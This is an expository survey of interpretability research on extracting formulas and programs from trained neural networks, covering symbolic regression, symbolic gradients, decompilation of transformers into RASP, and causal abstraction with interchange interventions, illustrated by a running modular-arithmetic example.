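Many network components compute with continuous values and have no list of states to tabulate. Symbolic regression can still search for a formula that links a component's inputs to its outputs. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) released a tool that does this for networks written in the PyTorch software library. It runs the network on sample data, records the component's inputs and outputs, and searches for a formula for each output. The user can then replace the component with the chosen formulas in the forward pass and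 train the rest of the network further to adjust to them.

The search program, PySR, represents a formula as a tree. The leaves are variables and constants, and the other nodes are operations. The number of nodes measures the formula's complexity. PySR starts with several populations of formulas, repeatedly picks good ones, and makes altered copies. It may change an operation, add or remove a node, or swap branches between two formulas. It also periodically simplifies the formulas and adjusts their constants. It returns the best formula found at each level of complexity, called the Pareto front.

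PySR scores each formula by dividing the drop in the logarithm of the error by the number of nodes added, and picks the formula with the highest score. Picking the lowest error would favour needless detail, because a longer formula can almost always fit slightly better. The table below gives part of one list from Tan and colleagues, with scores calculated from their errors. The formulas leave out an overall factor and an added constant.

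| Complexity | Form of the formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Δx/r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | m₂Δx/r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m₂(Δx + Δy)/r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The best formula, by a narrow margin, has 18 nodes. It comes from a network trained on simulated particles that repel each other with a force proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance between them. One component of the network takes a pair of particles and outputs a "message". The network adds up each particle's messages, and a second component turns the total into an acceleration. The x-part of the true force is proportional to m₂Δx/r³. The message mixes the x- and y-parts, which is harmless as long as the second component can separate them.

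Tan and colleagues tested five versions of this network on four force laws and looked for two message formulas per law, or eight per version. The search found four formulas of the right form when messages could have 100 numbers. It found all eight when messages could have only two numbers, matching the two dimensions of the simulation, and also when training gradually cut the messages from 100 numbers to two. The count is slightly generous because it includes formulas with a small extra constant or only one of the two directions.

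The wider network predicted forces between electric charges slightly better than the narrow one, with an error of 18.20 compared with 19.12, yet the search found both formulas in the narrow network and neither in the wide one. So a network's accuracy is a poor guide to whether a search will find its formulas. The researchers also made the search easier by supplying Δx, Δy and r, which it would otherwise have had to build from raw positions.

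The formulas for 1/r and 1/r² forces did not include the mass of the particle receiving the message. Tan and colleagues explain that the component can compute accelerations directly, and that dividing the force by the receiving particle's mass cancels that mass. A network can split up a calculation differently from a textbook and get the same result.

They also experimented on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables. They hid the three variables in ten observed ones, trained a network to predict how these change, and then replaced its middle component with formulas. On held-out data from the same trajectory, the mean squared error rose from 8.18 to 15.65, and further training of the outer layers reduced it to 12.66. But over 200 trajectories from new starting points, the version with formulas predicted much better than the original network. The formulas evidently captured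 more of the Lorenz system than the network had, so, like the state machines of Omlin and Giles, they describe the system better than they describe the network.

Tan and colleagues also fitted formulas to the answers of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For sums of two three-digit numbers, the plain formula x₀ + x₁ was on the Pareto front, but PySR selected one with a sine and two reciprocals. They interpret the extra terms as systematic errors in mostly correct addition. The terms could also come from overfitting the sample, and testing whether the formula predicts the model's errors on new sums would help distinguish the two explanations.

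### Splitting a composed function

If a function has an inner and an outer part, with N candidate formulas for each, a search for the whole function must consider N² combinations. Tan and colleagues point out that fitting the parts separately reduces this to 2N formulas. With a thousand candidates for each part, that means 2,000 formulas instead of a million combinations.

The running example illustrates the saving. In the notation MIPS uses, which puts operations after their inputs, (ab + c) mod 7 becomes

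a b × c + 7 mod

The formula (ab + c) mod 7, written "a b × c + 7 mod", has seven symbols, one too many for the brute-force search. Splitting it at m = ab mod 7 gives "a b × 7 mod" and "m c + 7 mod", which have five symbols each. With repeats allowed, there are 81,920 ways to combine four items from a, b, c and 7 using three two-input operations chosen from a set of four, compared with 1,728 for the two halves together.

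Splitting requires a place in the network where the intermediate variable is available by itself. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) introduced a training method that can make such places visible. They give every neuron a position in space, penalise each connection in proportion to its length and strength, and occasionally swap neurons within a layer if this shortens the connections. Most connections shrink towards zero, and the remaining network is often simple enough to read from a diagram.

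One of their networks learned √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), the distance between two points. In one late layer, only a single neuron stayed active, and its activation correlated strongly with the sum under the root, which they call I. This makes it possible to fit one formula from the four inputs to the neuron and another from the neuron to the output. Sparsity made the network somewhat less accurate, raising the mean squared error from 0.00012 to 0.0013. On outputs between 0 and 2.83, the typical error rose from 0.011 to 0.036.

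This split makes the search only a little easier. If squaring counts as one operation, the full formula has ten nodes and the formula for I still has nine. Splitting again in an earlier layer, at x₁ − x₂ and x₃ − x₄, would help more.

### Recovery up to a transform

A neuron's strong correlation with the inner sum I doesn't prove that the neuron holds I. It might already hold the final answer, √I, because the two have a correlation of about 0.97 for inputs drawn as in this experiment. It could also hold 3I + 2 or I², since later layers can undo such changes.

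A hidden unit that carries an intermediate variable g may hold φ(g) for some invertible function φ. Ordinary symbolic regression has to fit φ and g together. Training does not require φ to be simple, so φ(g) may have no short formula even when g does.

Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, found a way to search for g without knowing φ. The gradient of a unit's activation is the list of its rates of change with respect to each input. By the chain rule,

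∇φ(g) = φ′(g) · ∇g

The factor φ′(g) is a single number, so it can rescale or reverse the gradient but can't otherwise change its direction. For inputs with x₁ − x₂ = 0.6 and x₃ − x₄ = 0.8, the gradient of I is (1.2, −1.2, 1.6, −1.6) and the gradient of √I is (0.6, −0.6, 0.8, −0.8). The two are identical once scaled to length 1.

The procedure is then:

1. Compute the unit's gradient at many inputs.
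2. Scale each gradient to length 1, which removes the size of φ′.
3. Search for a formula whose scaled gradients match.

Wetzel also proved the converse: if two functions have the same scaled gradients everywhere, each is an invertible function of the other. The proof assumes smooth functions and a region of inputs without gaps or holes. Because of the smoothness assumption, Wetzel advises against ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. Wetzel also removes the final sigmoid, which squeezes a classifier's output between 0 and 1 and flattens its gradients.

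Wetzel tested the method on classifiers trained to decide whether a formula's value exceeds a threshold. In the first six experiments, the method recovered the form of the original formula four times, counting cases where the result first had to be squared and rescaled, and gave approximations in the other two. A search for formulas that classify the data without a network recovered three.

In one of the experiments that gave an approximation, the classes were defined by whether x₁x₂/D > 1, where D is a sum of two squares. The search returned x₁x₂ − D, which gives the same classes because the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the difference is positive. Wetzel treats this as a failure to find the division, but the network might have learned something closer to the difference, in which case the returned formula would describe it better.

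Patel and Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, applied the method to units inside networks that had never seen the quantity in question as a label. Their training data indicated only which examples belonged together, such as two measurements of the same moving object. To do well, the networks had to find something that stays constant, such as energy. In all twelve experiments, the search found the known quantity up to sign, scale and small errors in the constants. Four of them were:

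| System | Known quantity | Formula found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 matrix | A₁₁A₂₂ − A₁₂A₂₁ | A₁₂A₂₁ − A₁₁A₂₂ |
| Motion, potential ½x² | ½v² + ½x² | v² + x² |
| Motion, potential ½x² + ¼x⁴ | ½v² + ½x² + ¼x⁴ | v² + x² + 0.513x⁴ |
| Motion, potential ½x² + eˣ⁺¹ | ½v² + ½x² + eˣ⁺¹ | v² + x² + eˣ⁺¹·⁶⁸⁴ |

The last formula closely matches twice the known energy. Doubling eˣ⁺¹ adds 0.693 to the exponent, making it x + 1.693, and the constant in the recovered exponent is 1.684.

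The method discards φ, so it can't determine whether the neuron in the distance network holds I or √I, meaning whether the network has taken the square root yet. It also loses any threshold and can't identify a function of a single input. Wetzel suggests finding g first and then fitting the unit's activation as a function of g, which is an ordinary search with one variable.

The method doesn't apply directly to f because its inputs are on/off, with no values in between over which to measure a gradient. But a gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which a function stays constant, so instead of matching gradient directions, one can match the sets of inputs that share a value. For ab mod 7, the pairs (a, b) fall into seven such sets, one for each product. A hidden unit that sorts the pairs into the same seven sets encodes ab mod 7, whatever numbers it uses for them. A computer can try all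 5,040 permutations of the seven labels to find which gives the shortest formula for the next step. With modulus 113, there are too many permutations to try, and only a guided guess, such as the logarithm order for multiplication, would be practical.

### Behaviour is not mechanism

Wetzel's seventh experiment shows that a formula can reproduce the right answers without describing the network. In one class of data, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were both above 1, and in the other both were below 1, so either product was enough to tell the classes apart. A direct search for a classifying formula returned x₁x₂ alone. The gradient method found that the network used x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and the network's output correlated strongly with that sum but only weakly with either product.

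But even the correct sum describes only what the network computes. Wetzel calls this functional interpretation, whereas mechanistic interpretation explains how the network computes it. The components that Tan and colleagues replaced in their particle networks each had three hidden layers of 300 units. A formula for the force matches a component's inputs and outputs but doesn't explain what any of those 900 units contribute. MIPS looks at hidden states between steps, but it also treats the small networks that update those states as tables of inputs and outputs to fit with formulas.

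Putting a formula back into the forward pass tests whether the rest of the network still works with it. This is useful because a small error in one component can have large effects later, but it's weak evidence about mechanism because networks can keep working with crude replacements. Tan and colleagues replaced the MLP in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 28-layer language model, with eight formulas based on 32 summary values. The model ran 2.4% faster, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 0.444. The replacement may be worthwhile for speed, but this result doesn't show what the original layer did.

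Explaining the weights as well requires tracing how they produce the formula, as Zhong and colleagues did for one of their small networks. The probability version of the controllers built by Papazov and colleagues comes closest to avoiding this work, because after the final training its weights are very nearly the machine's transition table. This result depends on a restricted architecture and an added penalty, so the method is more useful for building readable networks than for reading ordinary ones.

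## Turning a trained transformer into a short program

Transformers have no hidden state that passes from one step to the next, so MIPS has nothing to tabulate in them. They move information along a sequence with attention. At each position, an attention head computes a query and compares it with the keys from that position and every earlier one. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of what those positions hold. The head in effect copies from a single position if one score is far above the others, and takes a plain average if all the scores are equal.

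In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language with operations for the same steps. A select operation compares queries with keys, an aggregate operation combines the values at the selected positions, and element-wise operations transform each position separately, as an MLP does. A single RASP program runs on sequences of different lengths.

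Theorists had conjectured that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. But a task can have a short program without any trained network using it. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues looked for short RASP programs inside ordinary trained transformers (*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, 2026).

### Rewriting the network as code

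Their method first translates the whole network into a dialect called D-RASP. The vector at each position starts as the sum of two parts, one for the token (the symbol at that position) and one for the position's number. When a head compares two positions, it multiplies two such sums, so the score expands into four terms:

score = tᵀ(EᵀQᵀKE)t′ + tᵀ(EᵀQᵀKP)p′ + pᵀ(PᵀQᵀKE)t′ + pᵀ(PᵀQᵀKP)p′

The token t and position p supply the query, and t′ and p′ supply the key. E and P turn tokens and positions into vectors, and Q and K are the head's weights. Each bracket is a table. The table in the first term has a row and a column for every symbol, and each entry is the score for a pair of symbols. The network's hidden units, which rarely mean anything individually, no longer appear.

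This settles the choice of basis, though not always in the most helpful way. If a network computed with waves, as networks for modular addition do, an analyst would get a table of numbers and still have to recognize the waves in it.

The same expansion applies to later layers, with a separate variable for every route by which information can reach them. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting program computes exactly the same function as the transformer, but the expansion works only if a fixed scale can replace the varying one in layer normalisation. Transformers usually include this step, which rescales each vector by its own spread before a layer uses it.

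The program is exact, but it becomes far too long to read as layers are added. A network with one layer and four heads becomes 56 lines, and one with four layers and four heads becomes 16,201,616 lines. In the larger network, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, up to 20,000, and every head needs a select operation for each pair of variables that can reach it.

### Cutting the program down

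To avoid writing out millions of lines, the researchers first prune connections between whole components, then individual routes through the network, and finally individual select operations. Each connection has a switch that, when off, replaces the connection's usual signal with a learned constant. Training adjusts all the switches at once, with a penalty for each connection that stays on and another for any change in the network's output probabilities. The same training finds the fixed scales that replace layer normalisation.

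The remaining program still contains learned tables and functions. The method tries to replace each with a primitive from a small library, such as "match the same token", "look at the previous position" or "keep only the largest entry". It accepts a replacement if the program still agrees well enough with the network. If no primitive fits a table, further training pushes the table's entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers. This training uses the task's right answers, which could move the program towards the target function and away from the network, but a check on agreement limits how far it can drift.

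### A sorting program, line by line

One of the networks learned to sort lists of numbers. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, followed by a separator, it writes 4, 9, 10, 15 and an end marker. It has one layer and one head, and its recovered program has five lines, shown here in slightly simplified notation:

1. `s = select(query=token, key=token, table=A)`. The learned table A gives a score to each pair of numbers. The score is highest for numbers slightly larger than the current one.
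2. `a = aggregate(s, token)`. This averages the tokens using weights based on those scores. If the network has just written 4, most of the weight goes to 9.
3. `b = elementwise(a)`. This picks out the largest entry, here 9. When no larger number is left in the list, the weights are spread widely, and the operation turns that pattern into the end marker.
4. `scores = project(b)`. This passes the result on as the output scores.
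5. `prediction = softmax(scores)`. This turns the scores into probabilities.

The separator gives most weight to the smallest number, which starts the list. No primitive matched line 3, so the researchers worked out its role from sample inputs.

Another program, for strings of brackets nested at most four deep, has four lines. It takes an unweighted average over everything read so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share gives the length, which is enough to recover the counts from the shares. The program allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the start marker's share, which means the depth is below four.

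### Short programs with large tables

Huang and colleagues count decompilation as successful if agreement reaches 90% on inputs of up to 150 symbols. Some of the results are:

| Task | Layers, heads, width | Lines | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 1, 4, 256 | 3 | 99% |
| Most frequent letter | 4, 4, 256 | 3 | 100% |
| Sorting | 1, 1, 256 | 5 | 90% |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 4, 1, 64 | 7 | 97% |
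| Copying in reverse | 4, 1, 256 | 9 | 98% |
| Counting from one number to another | 1, 4, 256 | 10 | 92% |
| Brackets, depth up to 4 | 1, 2, 256 | 4 | 99% |
| Brackets, depth up to 12 | 4, 2, 256 | 14 | 99% |

The measure is strict, because a single different prediction makes the whole sequence count as a disagreement. If errors were independent, 90% agreement on whole lists of 75 numbers would mean about 99.9% agreement on individual predictions.

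Even so, the target function would often agree with the network more than the recovered program does. The sorting network, for example, is right on about 99% of lists, so a plain sorting routine would match it more often. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence for these programs than their origin. Each remaining line corresponds to an identifiable part of the network, and cutting off the other parts left the network's behaviour mostly intact. The final clean-up can also reduce agreement. For a second network trained on the interleaved majority votes, agreement fell from 92% to 80% when primitives replaced its learned parts.

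The number of lines makes the programs look simpler than they are. Primitives replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the output projections and 19% of the MLP operations. The other operations contain learned tables or functions that a person has to interpret. Table A in the sorting program has more than 22,000 entries, which a person summarized as "slightly larger numbers score highest".

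An extreme case is a nine-line program for copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice. It combines the last three symbols into a single variable with at least 4,096 possible values, then compares these values with each other using a table of nearly 17 million entries, roughly ten times the expected number of weights in a network of this size. The table follows a simple rule, but a reader couldn't tell that from the line count.

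The same problem would arise with f(a, b, c) = (ab + c) mod 7. The library includes a primitive that combines several variables into one, so a program of a few lines could still be only a lookup table. It would fetch a, b and c, combine them into one of 343 values and look up the answer.

The copying task also shows that a network can change its method without changing its results. At training step 3,300, the network compared the current and previous symbols separately and added the two scores, so the position where both matched scored highest. Later, it used the combined variable instead. Its accuracy was almost perfect with both methods.

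Different networks can also lead to the same program. Ten networks trained from different seeds to find the most frequent letter had seven different patterns of remaining connections, but all ten yielded the same program.

### When decompilation fails

Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on longer ones. They counted a network as generalising if it got at least 90% right at lengths from 101 to 150. For each task, they picked the network that generalised best from a search over up to 108 settings, and for some tasks they kept others for comparison.

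On the eleven algorithmic tasks, decompilation succeeded for all the networks that generalised and none of the others. At least one network generalised on eight of these tasks, but none did on copying strings with repeats, deciding whether the number of ones is even, or adding binary numbers. On 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by rules), decompilation succeeded for 9 of the 14 networks that generalised and none of the other three.

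The researchers take this as support for the conjecture about RASP and longer inputs, and regard the failures as a finding about the networks rather than a weakness of the method. The failures provide some reassurance, since we would learn little from a method that returned a short program for every network. But they don't show that the networks on which the method failed have no short program.

Most of these failures happen at the first step, when the researchers replace layer normalisation with a fixed scale. Three of the formal-language networks that failed had only one layer and one head and were right on every test input at every length. A network of that size translates into about 13 lines before any pruning, so program length can't have caused these three failures.

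The test is also harder for networks that don't generalise. About two thirds of the test inputs are longer than any in training, and a failing network may get all of these wrong. A program can match a generalising network by giving the right answers, but to match a failing one it must reproduce thousands of mistakes, which may follow no simple rule. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and did badly on the longest inputs. When they required agreement only up to length 50, three of the six became decompilable. For the other three, agreement stayed close to zero once they had fixed the scales.

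Results from other seeds weaken the contrast further. Across 80 networks, ten for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, at least three were decompilable but did not generalise, and at least three generalised but were not decompilable.

There is some evidence that the failing networks are more tangled. Even with their original layer normalisation, most needed a large share of their connections to keep 90% agreement. But a dense network can still compute something simple, because a short calculation can be spread over many units.

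Whether a program is short also depends on the language. One of the failures was on strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Theory predicts that C-RASP, a close relative of D-RASP, can't express this rule, but a finite-state machine can with only a couple of states. The failures show only that this method found no short D-RASP program for those networks. Huang and colleagues accept that the method can miss such a program and consider this uncommon, though it failed on 5 of the 14 formal-language networks that generalised.

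### A transformer built for extraction

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, avoid many of these difficulties by changing the network. At each position, their Discrete Transformer keeps a list of separate numbers instead of a single vector that every layer adds to. Each component selects its inputs from the list and appends its result. Attention heads can only copy a number from one position to another. Small MLPs, which usually take two numbers and return one, do all the nonlinear arithmetic. The final answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list.

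Each choice of input starts as a blend of all the options. During training, a setting called the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1, which gradually turns each blend into a single choice. The loss drops slightly before the choices settle, so the network learns the task before its structure is fully discrete.

The extraction then handles attention and arithmetic separately:

1. For each attention head, test two hypotheses: that it copies from a fixed distance back, or that it copies the largest or smallest number in a recent window. These are checks against a threshold, not statistical tests with significance levels.
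2. For each small MLP, search for a formula with PySR, the symbolic regression program used in SymTorch.
3. Start from the numbers with large weights in the final sum and substitute backwards until only the inputs remain.

Some heads match neither hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues found that these were redundant or had negligible effect in their benchmark.

One of the tasks is addition mod 2 of the last two inputs, x and y. The extracted code contains an MLP formula and a weighted sum, with coefficients rounded to two decimals:

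v = 3.57(y − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17y

Multiplying this out gives x + y − 2xy, apart from rounding. This formula differs from those of the two small ReLU networks for addition mod 2, but it gives the same four answers.

The extracted programs scored 100% on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. Both methods fell short of 100% on three tasks, where the Discrete Transformer's programs were right 67% of the time on division by 3, 2% on a physics task called "magnetic" and 98% on balanced brackets. MIPS scored 100% on binary addition, while the Discrete Transformer's program scored 99%. These figures measure whether the programs give the right answers, not whether they agree with the networks.

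The selection of tasks favours both methods. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules PySR's usual operators can't express, and MIPS had solved only about half of its full benchmark. The Discrete Transformer has a clearer advantage on five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average. MIPS can't handle these tasks, and the Discrete Transformer recovered programs with small errors for all five.

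### Ordinary networks or readable ones

A researcher who wants a program for a task has good reasons to prefer the Discrete Transformer. Its programs are explicit formulas without large learned tables, and every number in the network they come from has a known origin. However, it handles a narrower range of tasks. Combining information from many positions may require more layers as the sequence gets longer, and Zhang and colleagues tested only small models. Networks larger than a task needs also tend to produce longer programs with duplicate steps, though a penalty on the output weights reduces this.

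The restrictions also affect which algorithm the network learns. To find the larger of two neighbouring numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally uses its MLPs to compute y + ReLU(x − y). When the researchers removed the MLPs, it learned to find the larger number with attention and copy it. On a spring task, it normally learned y_t = y_{t−1} − y_{t−2} + x_t, where x is the input and y the output. Without access to the last two outputs, it learned y_t = −y_{t−3} + x_t + x_{t−1}, which follows from substituting the original rule for y_{t−1}.

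This control is useful for finding alternative solutions, but it limits how far the results apply to ordinary networks. The results show that training can find a short program when the architecture allows few other kinds of solution. An ordinary transformer trained on the same data can spread a calculation over many units or memorise parts of it, and training may not favour the short program.

For f, the restriction would almost settle in advance whether the network computes ab. No two-input MLP can compute f in one step, and no sum of two-input functions equals f, so the network would have to compute an intermediate result. Computing ab and then adding c takes two steps, while going through a + c/b takes three. Finding ab in a Discrete Transformer would therefore be weak evidence that an ordinary network computes it.

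Decompiling an ordinary transformer addresses the question more directly, but the procedure changes the network. Huang and colleagues replace its normalisation, refit some of its MLPs and retrain some of its tables before anyone reads the program. The effect of these changes would be easiest to judge on networks whose algorithm is already known. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of such networks. It compiles RASP programs into weights, then trains new transformers to carry out the same steps with more natural-looking weights.

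## Testing whether the program's steps are the network's steps

A recovered program can match a network on every input and still list steps that the network never takes. For example, a network could compute f(a, b, c) = (ab + c) mod 7 by finding m = ab and then adding c, or by finding n = a + c/b and then multiplying by b. Both routes give the same answers on all 343 inputs, so only evidence from inside the network can show which one it takes.

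*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) places algorithms at a level above a network's weights and activations and below its table of inputs and outputs. The weights and activations determine everything the network does, but a person can't see its steps just by looking at them. Many algorithms can produce the same table of inputs and outputs. Researchers can test claims about the algorithm by experiment, and are better placed to do so than people who study brains or economies, because they can measure and change any value inside a network exactly.

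### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

The theory treats both the program and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. The program that uses m has five variables: a, b, c, m and the output. In the network, every unit is a variable. To intervene on a variable, we replace its rule with a fixed value and compute everything that depends on it as usual. If we set m to 1 while c is 4, the program outputs 5, whatever a and b are.

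An alignment map connects the two models. For each variable in the program, it names a group of units in the network and gives a rule for turning their activations into a value of that variable. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if translating and intervening can happen in either order:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the program and i is an intervention on the network. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the resulting values with τ. On the right, we translate the intervention with ω, apply it to the program and run the program. The results must match for every intervention the map covers.

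*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example. The program takes four bits and checks whether x₁ = x₂, whether x₃ = x₄, and whether those two answers are the same. The network's first hidden layer contains ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), like one of the two hand-built networks for addition mod 2, and a similar pair of units for x₃ and x₄. The map assigns the first pair of units to the program's first comparison, which counts as true when the two activations are equal. Both are 0 if x₁ = x₂, and otherwise one of them is 1. The network's second hidden layer has no counterpart in the program, which the definition allows because an abstraction may leave out detail.

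In this example, each variable has its own units, but trained networks often spread a quantity over many units that also carry other quantities. *Causal Abstraction* therefore allows the map to first convert the activations to new coordinates, without losing information, and then assign those coordinates to variables.

In an interchange intervention, the fixed value comes from another run. We run the network on a source input and record the activations at the chosen location. Then we run it on a base input, replace the activations there with the recorded ones, and read the output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which this output matches the program's output after the same swap. With 343 inputs there are 343² = 117,649 pairs, few enough to test them all.

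### The swap in the running example

In this example, the base is (2, 3, 4), with m = 6, n = 1 and an output of 3, and the source is (5, 3, 1), with m = 1 and n = 3. If the location holds m, the network now adds the source's product, 1, to the base's c, 4, and outputs 5. If the location holds n, the network multiplies the source's n, 3, by the base's b, also 3, and outputs 9 mod 7 = 2. The table gives the predictions for this source and three others, all with the same base. They come from arithmetic, not an experiment.

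| Source | If it holds m | If it holds n | If it holds the final answer | If it has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| (5, 4, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (5, 3, 4) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

The source (5, 3, 1) distinguishes m from n, but an output of 2 wouldn't show whether the location holds n or the final answer. The source (5, 4, 1) has the same product as the base, so the program predicts no change, and even a location that plays no part in the calculation passes the test. With (5, 3, 4), the predictions for m, n and the answer are the same. Only (1, 1, 1) gives four different predictions.

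A random output matches the prediction one time in seven, or 14.3%, and wrong locations score about the same. When we test for m over all pairs, a location with no effect scores 16.0%, because base and source have the same product in 16.0% of pairs. A location that holds the final answer scores 14.3%, as does one that holds n if we leave out inputs with b = 0. A score of 16% is therefore no evidence that a location holds m, so it's sensible to report a separate score for the 98,784 pairs whose products differ.

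A network can also score 100% without multiplying. Its first hidden layer could copy a, b and c into separate units, and later layers could look up the answer in a table of 343 entries. If we replace the base's values in the units for a and b with the source's, but leave those for c, the network gives the right answer for the source's a and b with the base's c, as the program with m predicts. The definition permits this because the alignment map itself may compute ab from a and b. The same swap doesn't work for the rival n, because n depends on all three inputs.

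So we should also check whether the location holds more than ab. Six pairs (a, b) have the product 6, among them (2, 3) and (5, 4). If the location holds only ab, all six should produce nearly the same activations there, whereas the copying network would produce six different patterns. The source (5, 4, 1), which was no use for detecting an effect, is useful here. (By this standard, even the network that compares bits falls slightly short, since its first two units still show which of x₁ and x₂ was larger.)

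### Fitting the map and scoring the rivals

For a trained network, the test has four steps:

1. **Find a candidate location.** In a network for f with two hidden layers, the first is the natural place to look for ab.
2. **Fit the alignment map on some input pairs.** Distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger and others developed, uses gradient descent to look for directions in activation space whose swap has the predicted effect.
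3. **Freeze the map and test it on other pairs.** As when training the network, the researcher should hold back some products with every value of c.
4. **Score rival programs on the same test pairs.** The program with n needs its own map, of the same type and with the same amount of fitting.

Fitting the map lets researchers find variables that the network spreads over many units, which they would otherwise miss. But it also makes the test easier to pass, and if the map can take any form, even untrained networks can pass. Early philosophical accounts of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation had a similar problem. They required only some mapping between the system's states and the computation's. Geiger and colleagues recount that a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many people that this requirement was too weak.

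The list of rival algorithms is another weak point. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) note in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that nobody has a systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. Someone who had never thought of n would test only m and might report a good score as proof.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, or addition mod 2. The network is small enough to search almost exhaustively, and they did so in two ways.

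The first search tested every possible subnetwork, or circuit, to see whether it could do the task with the rest of the network removed, and 85 got every answer right. The units in each of these 85 circuits were then labelled with logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with their activations. Each circuit could be labelled in 535.8 ways on average, which gives 45,543 labellings in total.

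The other search started from two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates. The researchers looked for units that could represent the algorithms' intermediate values. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, across a total of 159 different alignment maps, so a perfect score did not show which algorithm the network used or which units carried it out.

Repeating the experiment with other seeds and sizes gave similar results. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment map that passed, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.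 In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts overstate how many different algorithms there are. For a second XOR network, the researchers listed the explanations individually, and some barely differ. Two of the labellings for one circuit disagree only about what the output unit would do if both of its inputs were 0, a case that none of the network's four possible inputs produces. Of the 56 XOR formulas tested on this network, four passed. One requires "not both" and "at least one" to be true, while another requires "both" and "neither" to be false. These two formulas use the same units with the labels 0 and 1 reversed.

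XOR is also unusually easy to pass by accident. It has four possible inputs, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source, and a random output is right half the time. For a fixed alignment map, an accidental perfect score on all 117,649 pairs for f would be far less likely. But larger networks offer more maps to try, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why.

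They consider several responses. Preferring the simplest circuit isn't enough, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and one extra unit seems a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. A stricter approach would require an explanation to account for the whole network and to justify each omission with causal evidence. In the running example, this could mean swapping in the source's values everywhere in a layer except the supposed location of ab. The network should then output the base's product plus the source's c. If it doesn't, something else in the layer may also carry information about ab. Researchers could also require an explanation to pass several kinds of test, as a proposal based on cognitive neuroscience recommends.

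Uniqueness may also be unattainable. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

### Confidence bounds for intervention scores

With modulus 113, there would be about two trillion pairs of base and source, so researchers would have to sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to calculate error margins for such samples. One first has to state which inputs and which interventions the score averages over. If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, the true score lies within

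√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points.

This formula is invalid if researchers watch the score and stop when it looks good. Asiaee gives a version that holds however often they look, but its margin after 1,000 tests is 9.5 points. A more efficient version tracks an imaginary gambler for each possible true score, who makes a series of bets against that value. At 95% confidence, it rules the value out once the gambler's stake has grown 20-fold. In Asiaee's experiments, this version typically needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simpler one.

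Searching many locations and reporting the best one also inflates the score. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of locations. With 200 locations and 1,000 tests fixed in advance, this increases the margin from 4.3 to 6.7 points. To compare two explanations, Asiaee recommends running both on the same tests and calculating the margin for the difference between their scores, which often varies much less than the separate scores.

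The choice of interventions can matter more than any of this. To simplify a network that reads handwritten digits, Asiaee kept only the 256 of 512 units in one hidden layer whose activations varied most. The simplified network gave the same answer as the original in 99.0% of tests when each test swapped about a tenth of the 256 units between two images, but in only 68.9% when each test swapped about half. Either score, though correct, would mislead a reader who didn't know how many units had been swapped.

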